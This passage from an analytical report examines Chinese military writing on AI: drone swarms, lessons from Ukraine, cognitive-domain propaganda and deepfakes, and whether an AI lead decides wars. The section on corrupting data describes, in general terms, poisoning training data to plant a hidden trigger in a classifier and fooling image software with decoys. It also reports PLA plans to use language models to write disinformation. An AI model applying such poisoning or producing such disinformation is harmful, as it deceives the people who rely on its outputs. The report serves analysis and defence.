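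Budgets and factory capacity make it harder to choose between many simple drones and a few excellent ones. An army that expects attrition must replace thousands of drones a week and accept that most will be simple. Relying on a few excellent machines allows better sensors and software in each, but makes losses hard to replace. Pei and Shi, who teach at the NDU, expect the numbers of cheap and expensive drones to increase together, which is plausible but doesn't settle how to divide a budget.

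Recent *PLA Daily* essays tend to favour large numbers of cheap weapons. A March 2026 essay said cheap swarms could partly replace the pursuit of peak performance in weapons. Wang and Yan want designers to use commercial technology, remove unnecessary features and build drones from modules and 3D-printed parts. They would send these expendable drones into the most dangerous parts of the enemy's defences. McCauley thinks such arguments could lead the PLA to give costly ships, aircraft and artillery a lower priority, but essays are weak evidence of what the PLA will buy.

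### The 2021 essay on attack and defence

In an essay published in *PLA Daily* on 21 July 2021, Yang and Gao argue that armies should develop the ability both to attack with unmanned forces and to defend against them. They say defence costs far more than attack because a defender seldom knows where the drones will come from or what they are meant to do, and so has to keep radars, interceptors, jammers and anti-submarine forces ready in many places. To show that drones are cheap, they compare the Predator with an American F-22 fighter at $123 million, about 41 times the price. This shows only that one aircraft costs less than another that does a different job. The defender's uncertainty is a much better reason to expect defence to be expensive.

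Yang and Gao recommend combining older air defences with lasers, high-power microwaves and jamming. Lasers and microwaves could make defences harder to saturate because they use electricity instead of a limited stock of missiles, though each weapon can still cover only a limited area. They also mention electronic deception, which Iran reportedly used in 2011 to capture an American RQ-170 stealth drone.

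They suggest that a defender can either attack what a swarm depends on, such as its mother ship, carriers and communications, or counter it with massed aircraft, artillery and drones. As an example of the second approach, they mistakenly cite a drone swarm squadron that Britain's air force formed in April 2020 to test ways of overwhelming an enemy's air defences.

Yang and Gao didn't think machines could win alone. They called unmanned warfare fairly primitive and expected teams of crewed and unmanned weapons to remain the most effective for a long time. They also described how Israel used drones in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982 to trick Syrian crews into switching on their radars. Israeli missiles then homed in on the signals and destroyed more than ten air-defence sites. The attack depended on the drones, the earlier reconnaissance and the missiles.

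### Lessons from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has since given the PLA much more evidence. Wang Dongyang (2026), in *乌军无人作战经验加速向多国扩散* ("Ukraine's experience of unmanned warfare is spreading faster to many countries"), describes an exercise in which a Ukrainian drone unit fought an American armoured brigade. Ukrainian scout drones found vehicles by their dust and heat, and attack drones followed. At first drones caused about 70 per cent of the brigade's losses, but after the Americans changed how they operated, the share fell below 30 per cent. This suggests that an army can adapt quickly to drones that surprise it, although the share may have fallen partly or wholly because other weapons destroyed more vehicles.

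Wang, a researcher at the AMS, attributes Ukraine's success to specialised drone units, close cooperation with artillery and constant changes in equipment. Ukraine created a separate drone service in June 2024 but also placed drone teams in ordinary brigades and battalions. It approved 413 new drone systems in the first half of 2026. Operators extend their range with relay drones and move soon after launching. Some guide their drones through fibre-optic cables, which the enemy cannot jam.

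Most of the drone warfare in Ukraine depends on human operators. Wang describes autonomous swarms, with a few people directing many drones, as Ukraine's next step. The war is therefore good evidence that cheap unmanned weapons matter, but weaker evidence for the self-organising swarms in Chinese theory.

A glossary beside Wang's article adds "low-altitude supremacy" (低空制权), or control over what drones can do near the ground, to the PLA's older list of supremacies. According to the glossary, the fight for it usually begins before the ground battle. The glossary also describes a "death zone", extending more than ten kilometres in front of the defenders' line, where drones can watch and strike almost anything that moves.

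Other PLA writers have studied countermeasures. Defense One (2024) reported a proposal to target drone operators with conventional firepower and portable jammers, as well as an air force competition to design ultra-low-cost drones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* cites a Chinese researcher who discussed how Ukraine had armed Magura V5 drone boats with anti-aircraft missiles to attack Russian helicopters. The PLA is also training to defend against drones. In January 2026, state television showed a navy unit facing several waves of explosive drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), a US Army intelligence paper, describes similar training in the ground forces.

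It is often difficult to tell which war a Chinese author has in mind. NIDS notes that *PLA Daily* frequently uses vague language, which makes explicit lessons from Ukraine hard to extract. The March 2026 essay on quantity doesn't mention Ukraine, but McCauley infers that the war influenced it.

*Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, argues that the PLA may be drawing the wrong lessons. ISW suspects that years of investment in AI swarms and large reconnaissance drones have led the PLA to undervalue attrition with cheap drones. The essays on mass production show that PLA writers have noticed attrition, but ISW could still be right about PLA spending. Swarms and attrition are also more compatible than ISW suggests, since Ukraine itself wants its cheap drones to be more autonomous.

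Geography may be a bigger obstacle to applying these lessons. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) found that the PLA is developing swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, much wider than the death zone in Ukraine. Many of the small drones used in Ukraine could not cross it, so the PLA would need larger, more expensive drones or mother ships to carry small ones. Taiwan's defenders could use short-range drones from the shore, because an invasion fleet would have to come to them.

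## Attacks on the enemy's perception and judgement

In Chinese military writers' third account of victory, an army influences the thinking of enemy commanders, soldiers and civilians until they make bad decisions or give up. They place this contest in the cognitive domain. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that writers considered it an important part of intelligentized warfare, and in some cases the most important. The writers reasoned that people will still start and end wars for political reasons, so changing what people think is the most effective way to win.

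### What the cognitive domain covers

*Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), a Jamestown Foundation paper by the RAND analyst Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, traces the term "cognitive domain" to a 2001 Pentagon report that added it to the physical and information domains. PLA authors were using the term by 2005, mainly to describe how commanders think in wartime. From about 2013 they worried that the United States would use social media to undermine Party rule, and they later saw that China could use the same methods against others.

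Zhu Xueling and Zeng Huafeng gave the term its broadest meaning in a *PLA Daily* essay on "mental control operations" (制脑作战), published on 17 October 2017, the day before Xi called for faster military intelligentization. They defined cognitive space as the area of feelings, perception, beliefs and values in which people reason their way to decisions. The operations they described use information and popular culture as weapons, against targets ranging from one person to the whole world. In a 2014 interview, Zeng had listed four tactics: manipulating perceptions through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing how elites think, and attacking the symbols of national identity.

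In March 2018, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning described a narrower contest, "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗). As China Brief describes it, each side tries to understand the battlefield faster and better than its opponent while damaging the opponent's understanding. Shen and Zhang expected this struggle to replace the older emphasis on controlling land, sea and air. Cognitive confrontation is close to intelligence supremacy and would involve measures such as jamming radars. Zeng's goal, by contrast, was "mind superiority" (制脑权, literally control of the brain), and an officer following Zhu and Zeng might make films to achieve it.

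The literature therefore uses one name for four activities, which work in different ways:

| Activity | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Populations | Posts that appear to come from local people |
| Deception | Commanders and their staff | An order in a forged voice |
| Corruption of data and algorithms | Computers | False reports in a command system |
| Direct influence on the brain | The nervous system | Electromagnetic stimulation |

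### Propaganda aimed at populations

The PLA tried to influence public opinion long before it had modern AI. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) dates its "Three Warfares" (psychological, public opinion and legal warfare) to the mid-2000s. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), of the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, write in *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations* that armies first attacked the enemy's mind through stratagem, then through propaganda in the mass media, and now through algorithms on social media. They still consider stratagem essential, because an algorithm can deliver a message to the right people but somebody has to decide what would persuade them.

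Chinese writers expect AI to make propaganda more precise and much cheaper to produce. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) describes 2023 *PLA Daily* articles that compare information to ammunition, which works best when it matches the target. The articles propose studying people's browsing and shopping records, as advertisers do, and using models such as ChatGPT to analyse public opinion and write disinformation.

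AI could also make the messages sound local. In 2017 a graduate student at a PLA political institute explained how to adapt mainland Mandarin for PTT, a Taiwanese discussion forum, because readers there easily spot outsiders. Naganuma (2025), in a Japanese study for NIDS of the PLA's cognitive operations, counts language as a weakness of both Chinese and Russian campaigns, and expects Chinese campaigns to become much harder to counter if generative AI removes that weakness. Current language models write fluently in dozens of languages, so most of the language barrier is already gone.

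PLA specialists have complained about their own methods. In 2018, engineers at Base 311, the main psychological warfare unit, admitted that the PLA had done little research on equipment for mainstream social networks. A 2019 article with authors from the same base proposed replacing false online identities run by hand with software that writes posts and chooses when to publish them. According to The Washington Times (2024), Li Bicheng, a PLA expert on information warfare, also thought earlier campaigns were so unsophisticated that adversaries could easily identify them.

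The PLA has since tried to buy such tools. Among the PLA's procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, CSET found one for a system that would use large language models to gather "cognitive domain information" from the internet and analyse potential targets. Another sought a platform to simulate how messages spread through social networks and how public opinion changes. Most requests in CSET's collection had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than finished systems.

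AI will probably help the PLA produce and aim more propaganda, but it is much less certain that the propaganda will change minds. *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* (Defense One, 2023) reported that RAND researchers considered Taiwan's 2024 presidential election the logical next target for Chinese generative AI. Taiwanese voters still elected Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing had denounced as a separatist, though one election can't show that the propaganda had no effect.

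### Deceiving commanders

In December 2011, before the word "deepfake" existed, a researcher at the Chinese military university NUDT proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead enemy decision-makers. AI has since made such forgeries inexpensive. One PLA request in CSET's collection is for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, replace faces and generate scenes with sound. The PLA also requested software to detect deepfakes, so it evidently expects to be a target.

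A forged order is most dangerous to a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters and can't check it. Most armies confirm important orders with codes or over a second channel. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, but he exposed it within hours. A better forgery might fool people for longer, but it would still have to pass the army's checks on orders.

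Confusing a commander is easier than planting a particular false belief, because the attack succeeds if the commander merely hesitates. A PLA text on air warfare, quoted by Gertz (2026), proposes making the enemy's "cognitive environment complex" until its air-warfare system suffers "cognitive collapse". An attacker could do this with drones, decoys and jamming, potentially coordinated by AI, that force the staff to assess hundreds of contacts at once. This is the most credible form of deception in the Chinese texts.

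Forgery can also mislead the analysts who brief commanders. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (2025) warns that generative AI could reduce the value of open-source intelligence, and that Chinese counterintelligence agencies could use it to do this. Invented posts about a brigade's movements might take up hours of an analyst's time even if they convince nobody.

### Corrupting data and algorithms

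An army that relies on AI gives its enemy a reason to attack its data. The writers surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected attacks that falsify, block or manipulate data to become more common, because they slow an enemy's reactions and cause errors of judgement. The idea predates the current interest in AI. A 2013 AMS teaching guide recommended planting false information in an enemy's information system so that its command would make wrong decisions. In May 2020 an essay in PLA Daily said that algorithms based on big data are still fragile when fed "poisonous" data, a weakness that the PLA's own systems share.

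An attacker can deceive the enemy's software while it is in use. For example, a program that searches satellite images might find 18 of an army's 20 missile launchers. If the army adds 80 decoys and the program mistakes 72 of them for launchers, it reports 90 launchers, of which only one in five is real. If analysts take ten minutes to check each one, they need 15 hours instead of three.

Poisoning the training data is harder to do but less likely to be noticed. An attacker might insert altered pictures so that the program learns to classify any warship with a certain pattern on its deck as a merchant vessel. The program would then pass ordinary tests and fail only when the pattern appeared. Researchers have planted hidden triggers like this in laboratory experiments. To use one in a war, the attacker would need access to the training data, or to public data that the enemy had copied, long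 before the fighting began.

The evidence from real combat is thinner than Chinese writers suggest. One of them cited an attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria, which he dated to December 2017, although Russia reported it in January 2018. Russian troops took control of six of the drones by electronic warfare. The writer called this the prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", but it was ordinary electronic warfare, which clearly works against drones. The Russians interfered with the drones' electronics and did not change anyone's mind.

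Corrupted data can still affect people indirectly. A commander who discovers a few false reports may stop trusting the true ones, and an army that doesn't trust its computers loses much of the speed that AI was supposed to provide.

### Direct influence on the brain

Other writers mean the physical brain. In 2017 Major General He Fuchu, a biologist, forecast that the brain would become "a new combat space". According to an article for the Italian research institute T.wai (2026), biology is more central for PLA authors than for NATO, since a 2025 NATO report on cognitive warfare covers neuroscience but concentrates on information.

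A *PLA Daily* essay of 2020, by an author from the PLA Information Engineering University, shows what evidence these writers offer. Chinascope translated it under the title *Cognitive Warfare Has Entered the Era of Combat for Brain Control*. It describes four technologies that combine brain science with AI:

- Brain reading would extract images or speech from brain activity. The essay cites magnetic resonance scans that recover what a person sees, and a 2019 study that turned brain signals into speech.
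- Brain imitation would copy the way neurons process information, to make chips for robots and drones.
- Brain control would use electricity or magnetism to make enemy soldiers change orders or put down their weapons. The evidence is research on animals with electrodes in their brains.
- Brain strengthening would train an army's own soldiers. The essay cites an Israeli trial in which soldiers became more tolerant of stress.

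Only brain reading and brain control would be used against an enemy, and the research behind them depends on conditions that don't exist in battle. A magnetic resonance scanner weighs several tonnes, and the person inside has to lie still. The best-known speech experiments of 2019 used electrodes that surgeons had placed in epilepsy patients. Both methods need a cooperative subject, which an enemy is unlikely to be. The essay's author admits that there are "many hurdles" between the laboratory and the battlefield, and calls for ethical rules on brain research.

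Two other authors proposed using electroencephalograms (EEGs) to "inject" thoughts into an opponent's brain. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and can't put anything into it. Magnetic stimulation can affect the brain, but it needs a device held close to the head and has crude effects, such as making a finger twitch.

The boldest claims are poorly sourced. In November 2019 Lu Shaode wrote that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make large numbers of Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia was said to have a "zombie gun" that controls thoughts and behaviour. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that Lu cites only unnamed media reports. Readers therefore cannot check either story, and neither is good evidence that such weapons exist.

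In 2018, NUDT researchers proposed a cruder method, which was to use light, electromagnetic waves or microwaves to cause confusion and even hallucinations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga saw signs that China was already using such weapons, citing American complaints about lasers aimed at pilots near China's base in Djibouti and unexplained illnesses at the US consulate in Guangzhou. But lasers dazzle the eyes, and nobody had blamed a specific country for the illnesses. Injuring or disorienting people is also much easier than getting them to make the decision an attacker wants.

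### Winning without fighting

Chinese authors connect these attacks to the ancient strategist Sun Tzu, who held that the best general subdues the enemy without fighting. Zeng called cognitive warfare the ultimate form of this. In *PLA Daily* and similar sources, Naganuma also found the more modest aim of winning with little fighting, and a strong emphasis on helping the armed forces to win. Deceiving commanders and corrupting data mostly serve the modest aim, because they are most useful once a war has started. Only propaganda and intimidation have much chance of avoiding a war.

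Intimidation in turn depends on the ability to fight, since threats would frighten few people if China lacked the forces to carry them out. According to CSET, Beijing combines air and naval drills and blockade rehearsals with messages telling the Taiwanese public that resistance is futile. The PLA Air Force has also published a reportedly fake image of a bomber flying close to Taiwan's mountains.

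### Takagi's argument about Taiwan

*New Tech, New Concepts* (2022), by Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, is the most prominent account of the cognitive domain for Western readers. Takagi argued that American studies treated AI as a way to improve conventional warfare, while Chinese theorists wanted to use it in a new way, to control an enemy's will directly. He thought this would appeal to Beijing because an invasion of Taiwan would be difficult and cause heavy losses. Landing craft are vulnerable to missiles, the island is large, and an attack on American forces could bring the United States fully into the war.

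Takagi's main example is a scenario from a book by Pang Hongliang, who had proposed intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. A tiny robot, perhaps disguised as a small animal, enters the rooms of a president, members of Congress or senior commanders. It threatens them or their families with weapons, drugs or some future form of mind control, and delivers China's demands. Meanwhile, disinformation prepares the public to accept the resulting change of policy. In the nearest real case, China published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of spreading separatist propaganda, according to CSET.

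The claim that controlling the enemy's will is the core of intelligentized warfare rests on few sources. Takagi attributes it to "Chinese thinkers", but the footnoted version cites only Pang's book. Takagi also wrote that Xi had officially adopted Pang's theory, citing the 2019 white paper. The white paper mentions intelligentized warfare but, as Naganuma notes, contains nothing on cognitive warfare. Li Minghai's definition, which Takagi also quotes, lists the cognitive domain as one of seven domains in which forces fight.

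Takagi was partly right that American analysts had neglected the subject. The Pentagon's 2021 report on China defined intelligentized warfare without mentioning the cognitive domain, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga had written about it in 2019 and Pollpeter and Kerrigan in 2021. A later Pentagon report called AI a key enabler of Chinese psychological warfare, according to DefenseScoop. In April 2026, Giordano wrote in *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement* that the United States was exploring similar capabilities. Understanding has spread unevenly, though, and Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) found little appreciation of the Chinese concept in the US military.

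Takagi's own later work provides the best evidence against his original emphasis. He examined about 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory from 2023 and found that 132 discussed intelligentization. Of these, 40 covered decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive operations and 10 battlefield awareness. Only about one in nine of the articles on intelligentization therefore dealt with using AI in the cognitive domain. The count leaves out articles on cognitive operations that don't mention AI, so it may understate overall interest in such operations.

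*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found similar priorities in more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers. The main goals in those articles were to use AI to connect sensors with weapons, combine data and improve logistics.

In a March 2026 interview, Takagi said that intimidating elites and manipulating senior decision-makers "remain largely theoretical", and that *PLA Daily* essays from 2023 and 2024 discussed cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion. He still took the threat to Taiwan seriously, citing Taiwanese reports of a sharp rise in Chinese disinformation and automated accounts in 2025. This position fits the evidence much better than his original one.

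Takagi acknowledged from the start that a Chinese campaign against Taiwanese morale could fail. In the 1920s the Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would frighten civilians into demanding peace, but no country surrendered in the Second World War because of bombing alone. A campaign against Taiwanese morale could fail in the same way and still be dangerous. In *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a 2023 RAND report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga warned that China's leaders might come to believe that technology lets them predict or influence an enemy's decisions. They could then start a crisis over Taiwan, wrongly expecting their opponents not to fight.

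## Did Chinese writers say that an AI lead decides wars?

Chinese military writers often say that AI will be central to winning future wars. In the best-documented statements, they stop short of saying that the side ahead in AI must win. The boldest of these statements come from signed essays, not official policy. Readers can easily overinterpret them because the writers make four different claims about AI and victory in similar language, sometimes in the same article.

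### Four claims about AI and victory

In separate articles in 2019, Li Minghai and Dong Jianmin came close to claiming that an AI lead guarantees victory. As Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise them, the side with better algorithms would predict events on the battlefield faster and more accurately, and could achieve "winning without fighting". Chai Shan was more careful in *PLA Daily* that June, writing that the better an army's data, computing power and algorithms, "the greater the probability of victory". On that view, AI could greatly improve an army's chances without guaranteeing that it wins.

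Other writers treat intelligence supremacy as a requirement for victory. Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng call it a "key support," which implies that an army without it would struggle. But having it wouldn't guarantee victory, since an army with intelligence supremacy could still run out of missiles.

Official documents mostly claim that falling behind is dangerous, as when the 2019 defense white paper warns of "technology surprise." Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, traces this fear to the information revolution, when the PLA failed to keep pace with new technology. A government can hold this view without thinking that a lead decides wars. It may expect a country that is far behind to lose, but expect something else to decide a war between countries at about the same level.

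Some writers also claim that AI lets a weaker side overtake or beat a stronger one. In 2018, Lu Zhisheng wrote in *PLA Daily*, and Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang wrote in the newspaper *China Social Sciences Today*, that cheap robots and more effective AI could help weaker countries "even the odds". Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that weaker militaries could also use these weapons to defend themselves against the PLA.

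This hope pulls against the idea of guaranteed victory, though how strongly depends on what the weaker side lacks:

- If a country with fewer ships and aircraft wins because its AI is better, the leader in AI has still won, so there is no conflict.
- If a country behind in AI catches up before the war, whoever leads on the first day of fighting may still win, but an early lead is worth much less.
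- If a country wins with cheap drones and good tactics while it is still behind in AI, a lead guarantees nothing.

Lu, Zhao and Zhang come closest to contradicting the claim that an AI lead guarantees victory, because a weak country that buys cheap robots is unlikely to lead the world in AI.

### What eleven statements claimed

The table below compares eleven statements from 2016 to 2026. Official documents rank high in authority, and remarks by a senior officer responsible for the subject rank in the middle. Signed essays and academic articles rank low, even when *PLA Daily* printed them.

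The earliest is a May 2016 article by Yuan Yi in *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper. After AlphaGo's victory, Yuan wrote that AI might push informatized warfare towards an intelligentized form by transforming command. Jia and Wang later criticised the article for drawing a large conclusion from one famous case.

Three other essays, all from *PLA Daily*, discuss the consequences of an AI lead at greater length. *管控好智能化风险* ("Controlling the risks of intelligentization") (Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, 2020) warned of an arms race. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, 2025) considered how human-level AI would change war. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping how operational systems evolve towards intelligentization") (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, 2026) described armies that keep improving while they fight.

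| Date | Author | Authority | Statement | Claim it supports | Kind of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Yuan Yi | Low | AI may change the form of warfare | None of the four | None mentioned |
| March 2017 | Liu Guozhi | Medium | Armies that don't disrupt "will be disrupted" | Falling behind is dangerous; a weaker side can overtake | Research and fielded systems |
| July 2018 | Zhao and Zhang | Low | Cheap robots help weaker countries | A weaker side can win | Fielded systems |
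| January 2019 | Li Minghai | Low | Better algorithms can bring victory without fighting | Close to a guarantee | Models |
| June 2019 | Chai Shan | Low | Better AI makes victory more probable | A lead helps | Models, data and computing power |
| July 2019 | Defense white paper | High | China faces a technology gap | Falling behind is dangerous | Fielded systems |
| February 2020 | Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng | Low | Intelligence supremacy is the "key support" | Supremacy is needed | Fielded systems |
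| May 2020 | Xu and Yang | Low | No great power dares to fall behind | Falling behind is dangerous | Fielded systems |
| December 2020 | Jia and Wang | Low | AI strengthens deterrence between great powers | Evidence against a guarantee | Fielded systems |
| January 2025 | Rong and Hu | Low | China must guard against a surprise attack using AGI | Falling behind is dangerous; asks whether the weak could still win | Models and fielded systems |
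| November 2026 | Sheng and colleagues | Low | The army that improves faster gains as a war goes on | Close to a guarantee, with conditions | Fielded systems |

None of the eleven documents says outright that an AI lead guarantees victory. The only official one says only that falling behind is dangerous. By comparison, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

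Eleven statements cannot show that no Chinese writer ever said that an AI lead guarantees victory. *PLA Daily* alone has published a great many articles on intelligentized warfare. The 2018 and 2019 statements by individual writers come from English summaries by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who weren't looking for such guarantees and could have made the claims weaker or stronger than in the originals. The safest conclusion is that a guarantee of victory was not a standard claim, and that there is no sign of one in official policy.

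Most of the statements are about AI that forces can use in battle, but the State Council's 2017 plan for a "first-mover advantage" was about research and industry. A country could publish the best AI papers or train the best language model and still lack the drones, networks and trained crews that these military writers had in mind.

### The case for a decisive lead

No single author sets out a complete argument that the leader in AI must win, but it is possible to assemble a strong one from their claims:

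1. AI improves the whole operational system, from sensors to weapons.
2. The advantage compounds, because a better system also improves faster.
3. The side that is behind cannot close the gap during a war.
4. So the side that leads in AI wins.

The best support for compounding comes from Sheng and colleagues. They write that the capability of a traditional operational system is largely fixed before the fighting starts. In an intelligentized system, combat produces data, the data improves the algorithms, simulations test the changes, and the troops receive the new software. An army would do this "offline" in peacetime and "online" during a war. They write that a longer war makes the strong stronger and the weak weaker, which benefits the side whose system evolves faster.

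Whether AI improves the whole system depends on how far an army has changed. Sheng and colleagues describe three stages. At first an army adds AI to parts of its existing system, which makes those parts more efficient but does not change the structure. Once it uses enough AI, it rebuilds its command, units and organisation around the technology. In the last stage the system can learn and adapt by itself. Xi's instruction in July 2026 to build an intelligentized military system "gradually" suggests that the PLA has not got much further than the first stage.

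Jia and Wang give a physical reason to doubt that AI improves everything. A long-range radar needs a large antenna and a lot of power, which a small drone cannot carry, and great powers will still need airfields and aircraft carriers. AI makes it easier to attack these key nodes but does little to protect them. So a leader in AI could have the best means of paralysing its enemy's system and still be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

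The compounding premise is flawed because an army that is ahead does not necessarily improve faster. Suppose that army A starts a war with a capability of 120 and improves by 2 per cent a month, while army B starts at 100 and improves by 5 per cent. After six months A is barely ahead, at 135 to 134, and after a year B leads by 180 to 152. If both improved by 5 per cent, A would stay exactly 20 per cent ahead. Compounding favours the original leader only if its lead helps it to learn faster. Sheng and colleagues themselves write that under intelligentized conditions no preset advantage can last long.

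A leader might learn faster because it has more drones in the air collecting data. But the losing side also learns. The American brigade that exercised against Ukrainian drones, for example, soon changed how it operated. Models are also easier to imitate than weapons, as Chinese researchers showed when they trained military systems on the outputs of American models.

The claim that the gap cannot close during a war holds better for some kinds of equipment than others. Jia and Wang note that the American F-22 fighter took about 15 years from its prototype's first flight to entering service, and that an air force needs about five years to train a qualified fighter pilot. No country could catch up in fighters during a war of a few months. Catching up in AI is easier because software is easy to copy, and Ukraine has shown how quickly an army at war can change its drones. But a country without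 advanced chip factories could not build them during such a war.

The main problem with the argument is that a lead takes time to compound, and the side behind can use that time to catch up. The leader would probably stay ahead through a two-week war but have little chance to widen the gap. Over three years it could improve enormously, but so could its enemy, perhaps with help from allies. The argument works only if the leader keeps improving faster throughout the war, and nobody can know at the start whether it will.

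Even a lasting lead does not guarantee victory. American forces had an immense technological advantage over the Taliban for twenty years and still withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021. In *PLA Daily* in 2020, Yang Wang and Zuo Wentao made a similar point about command, writing that technology "will never automatically become a tactic for defeating the enemy".

Jia and Wang, otherwise among the most sceptical Chinese authors, accept a limited version of the argument. They write that if one side's OODA loop is much faster than the other's, the slower side cannot keep up and its system collapses. But they are describing campaigns and battles rather than whole wars, and it is hard to be much faster when both sides have good AI.

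Sheng and colleagues also say that AI could harm the army that relies on it most. People may not notice a system's mistake in time or be able to find its cause, because even the developers do not fully understand how the system reaches its decisions. Sheng and colleagues want armies to test AI's stability before using it and to hand a decision to people whenever the system has low confidence in its answer.

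They also warn that close connections between systems spread failures. If poisoned data corrupts a model or a cyberattack paralyses command, automated decisions could carry the failure from one node across the whole force. Their remedies include distributing the system and using AI to find and isolate faults. They also fear that highly autonomous offensive weapons will lower the threshold for conflict and increase misjudgement while international rules lag behind. So although they make the best case for compounding, they do not conclude that an army should race ahead without restraint.

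### Overtaking on the bend

Chinese writers often describe the hope of beating a stronger opponent as "leapfrog development" (跨越发展) or "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车). The second phrase comes from driving, where a car can pass a rival by cutting tightly round a curve. Liu Guozhi used it in March 2017, just before his warning about disruption, when he urged the PLA to seize the opportunity offered by disruptive technology.

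The reasoning is that a new form of warfare makes old advantages less valuable. If swarms could overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences, for example, decades of experience operating carriers would count for less. Kania saw this as a change in Chinese strategy. Since the 1990s the PLA had concentrated on "trump card" weapons aimed at weaknesses in American networks. With AI, it also hoped to innovate in fields where the United States had no decisive lead.

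Some of the writing is very enthusiastic. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an article by Ben Noon and Chris Bassler, mentions one author who expects *Star Wars* to "become a reality". Noon and Bassler say that such writings are not authoritative. Kania found other PLA writers who warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose uses for AI according to military need.

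The best objection to leapfrogging comes from Jia and Wang's description of AI as an "enabler", which works through the sensors, networks and weapons an army already has. Suppose AI adds 20 per cent to the strength of two armies, one at 100 and the other at 60. They rise to 120 and 72, and the gap grows from 40 to 48. To overtake the stronger army, the weaker one would have to use AI much better or find a use for it that makes the stronger army's equipment obsolete. In 2019 the Chinese government wrote that the PLA had not finished mechanization.

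China's position relative to the United States depends on the measure. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, acknowledged that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to the introduction to the English translation of Rong and Hu's essay. That is an advantage in research and training models. For military AI, Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States but is rapidly catching up. CSBA considers parity possible, in which case neither side would have a decisive lead.

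A Chinese strategist who believed in 2017 that the United States was ahead in AI, and that leads in AI always grow, should have concluded that China had already lost. The urgent articles of those years make more sense if their writers believed that China could still overtake the United States.

### Racing and striking first

In their essay of 7 May 2020, Xu and Yang write that AI is not yet strong enough to make military systems robust and predictable. They argue that countries will take the risk anyway, because AI could bring a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind a rival. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

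The table gives invented values for two countries that must each decide whether to field AI weapons early. In each pair, the first number is country A's result and the second is country B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fields early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain a point by fielding their weapons early, whatever the other does, so both do it and get 2, although both would have got 3 by waiting. The dilemma disappears if unreliable weapons do enough damage to their owner. Suppose accidents take 1.5 points from a country that fields early. It then gets 2.5 if the other side waits and 0.5 if it doesn't, while waiting would have brought 3 or 1, so waiting is the better choice. Xu and Yang's argument therefore depends on leaders caring more about falling behind than about accidents, which is plausible but not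 inevitable.

Governments will race in this way if each fears being the only one without the technology, even when no one believes that a lead guarantees victory.

Xu and Yang also fear that AI will encourage countries to strike first. They imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war begins, AI locks onto targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans fast, precise attacks. This leaves the enemy even less time to respond, so each side becomes more inclined to attack first. Unmanned vehicles add to the danger because they blur the line between reconnaissance and attack, and a country might mistake a reconnaissance drone for the start of an assault.

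Other writers were more enthusiastic. In December 2019 Chong Zhiqiang wrote that intelligentized warfare would strengthen the ability to strike first, which he called the "eternal winning mechanism". Wang Ronghui thought that autonomous weapons hidden in advance would suit surprise attacks. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who describe both articles in their survey, found no Chinese discussion of how first strikes could escalate a war. But Xu and Yang's essay, which appeared in *PLA Daily* during the period the survey covers, discusses this.

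If striking first matters so much, a lead matters less, because a country that is behind could attack before the leader is ready. The two ideas are especially dangerous together, because a government that believes leads compound may decide that its chances will never be better than they are now. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly because American shipbuilding would soon leave its navy hopelessly behind, and it lost the war even though the surprise succeeded.

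Some Chinese authors, including Zhao and Zhang, expected fear of AI weapons to lead states to limit them instead. Zhao and Zhang, who also wrote about first strikes and about weaker countries offsetting the advantages of stronger ones, compared the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear war.

### Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on AGI

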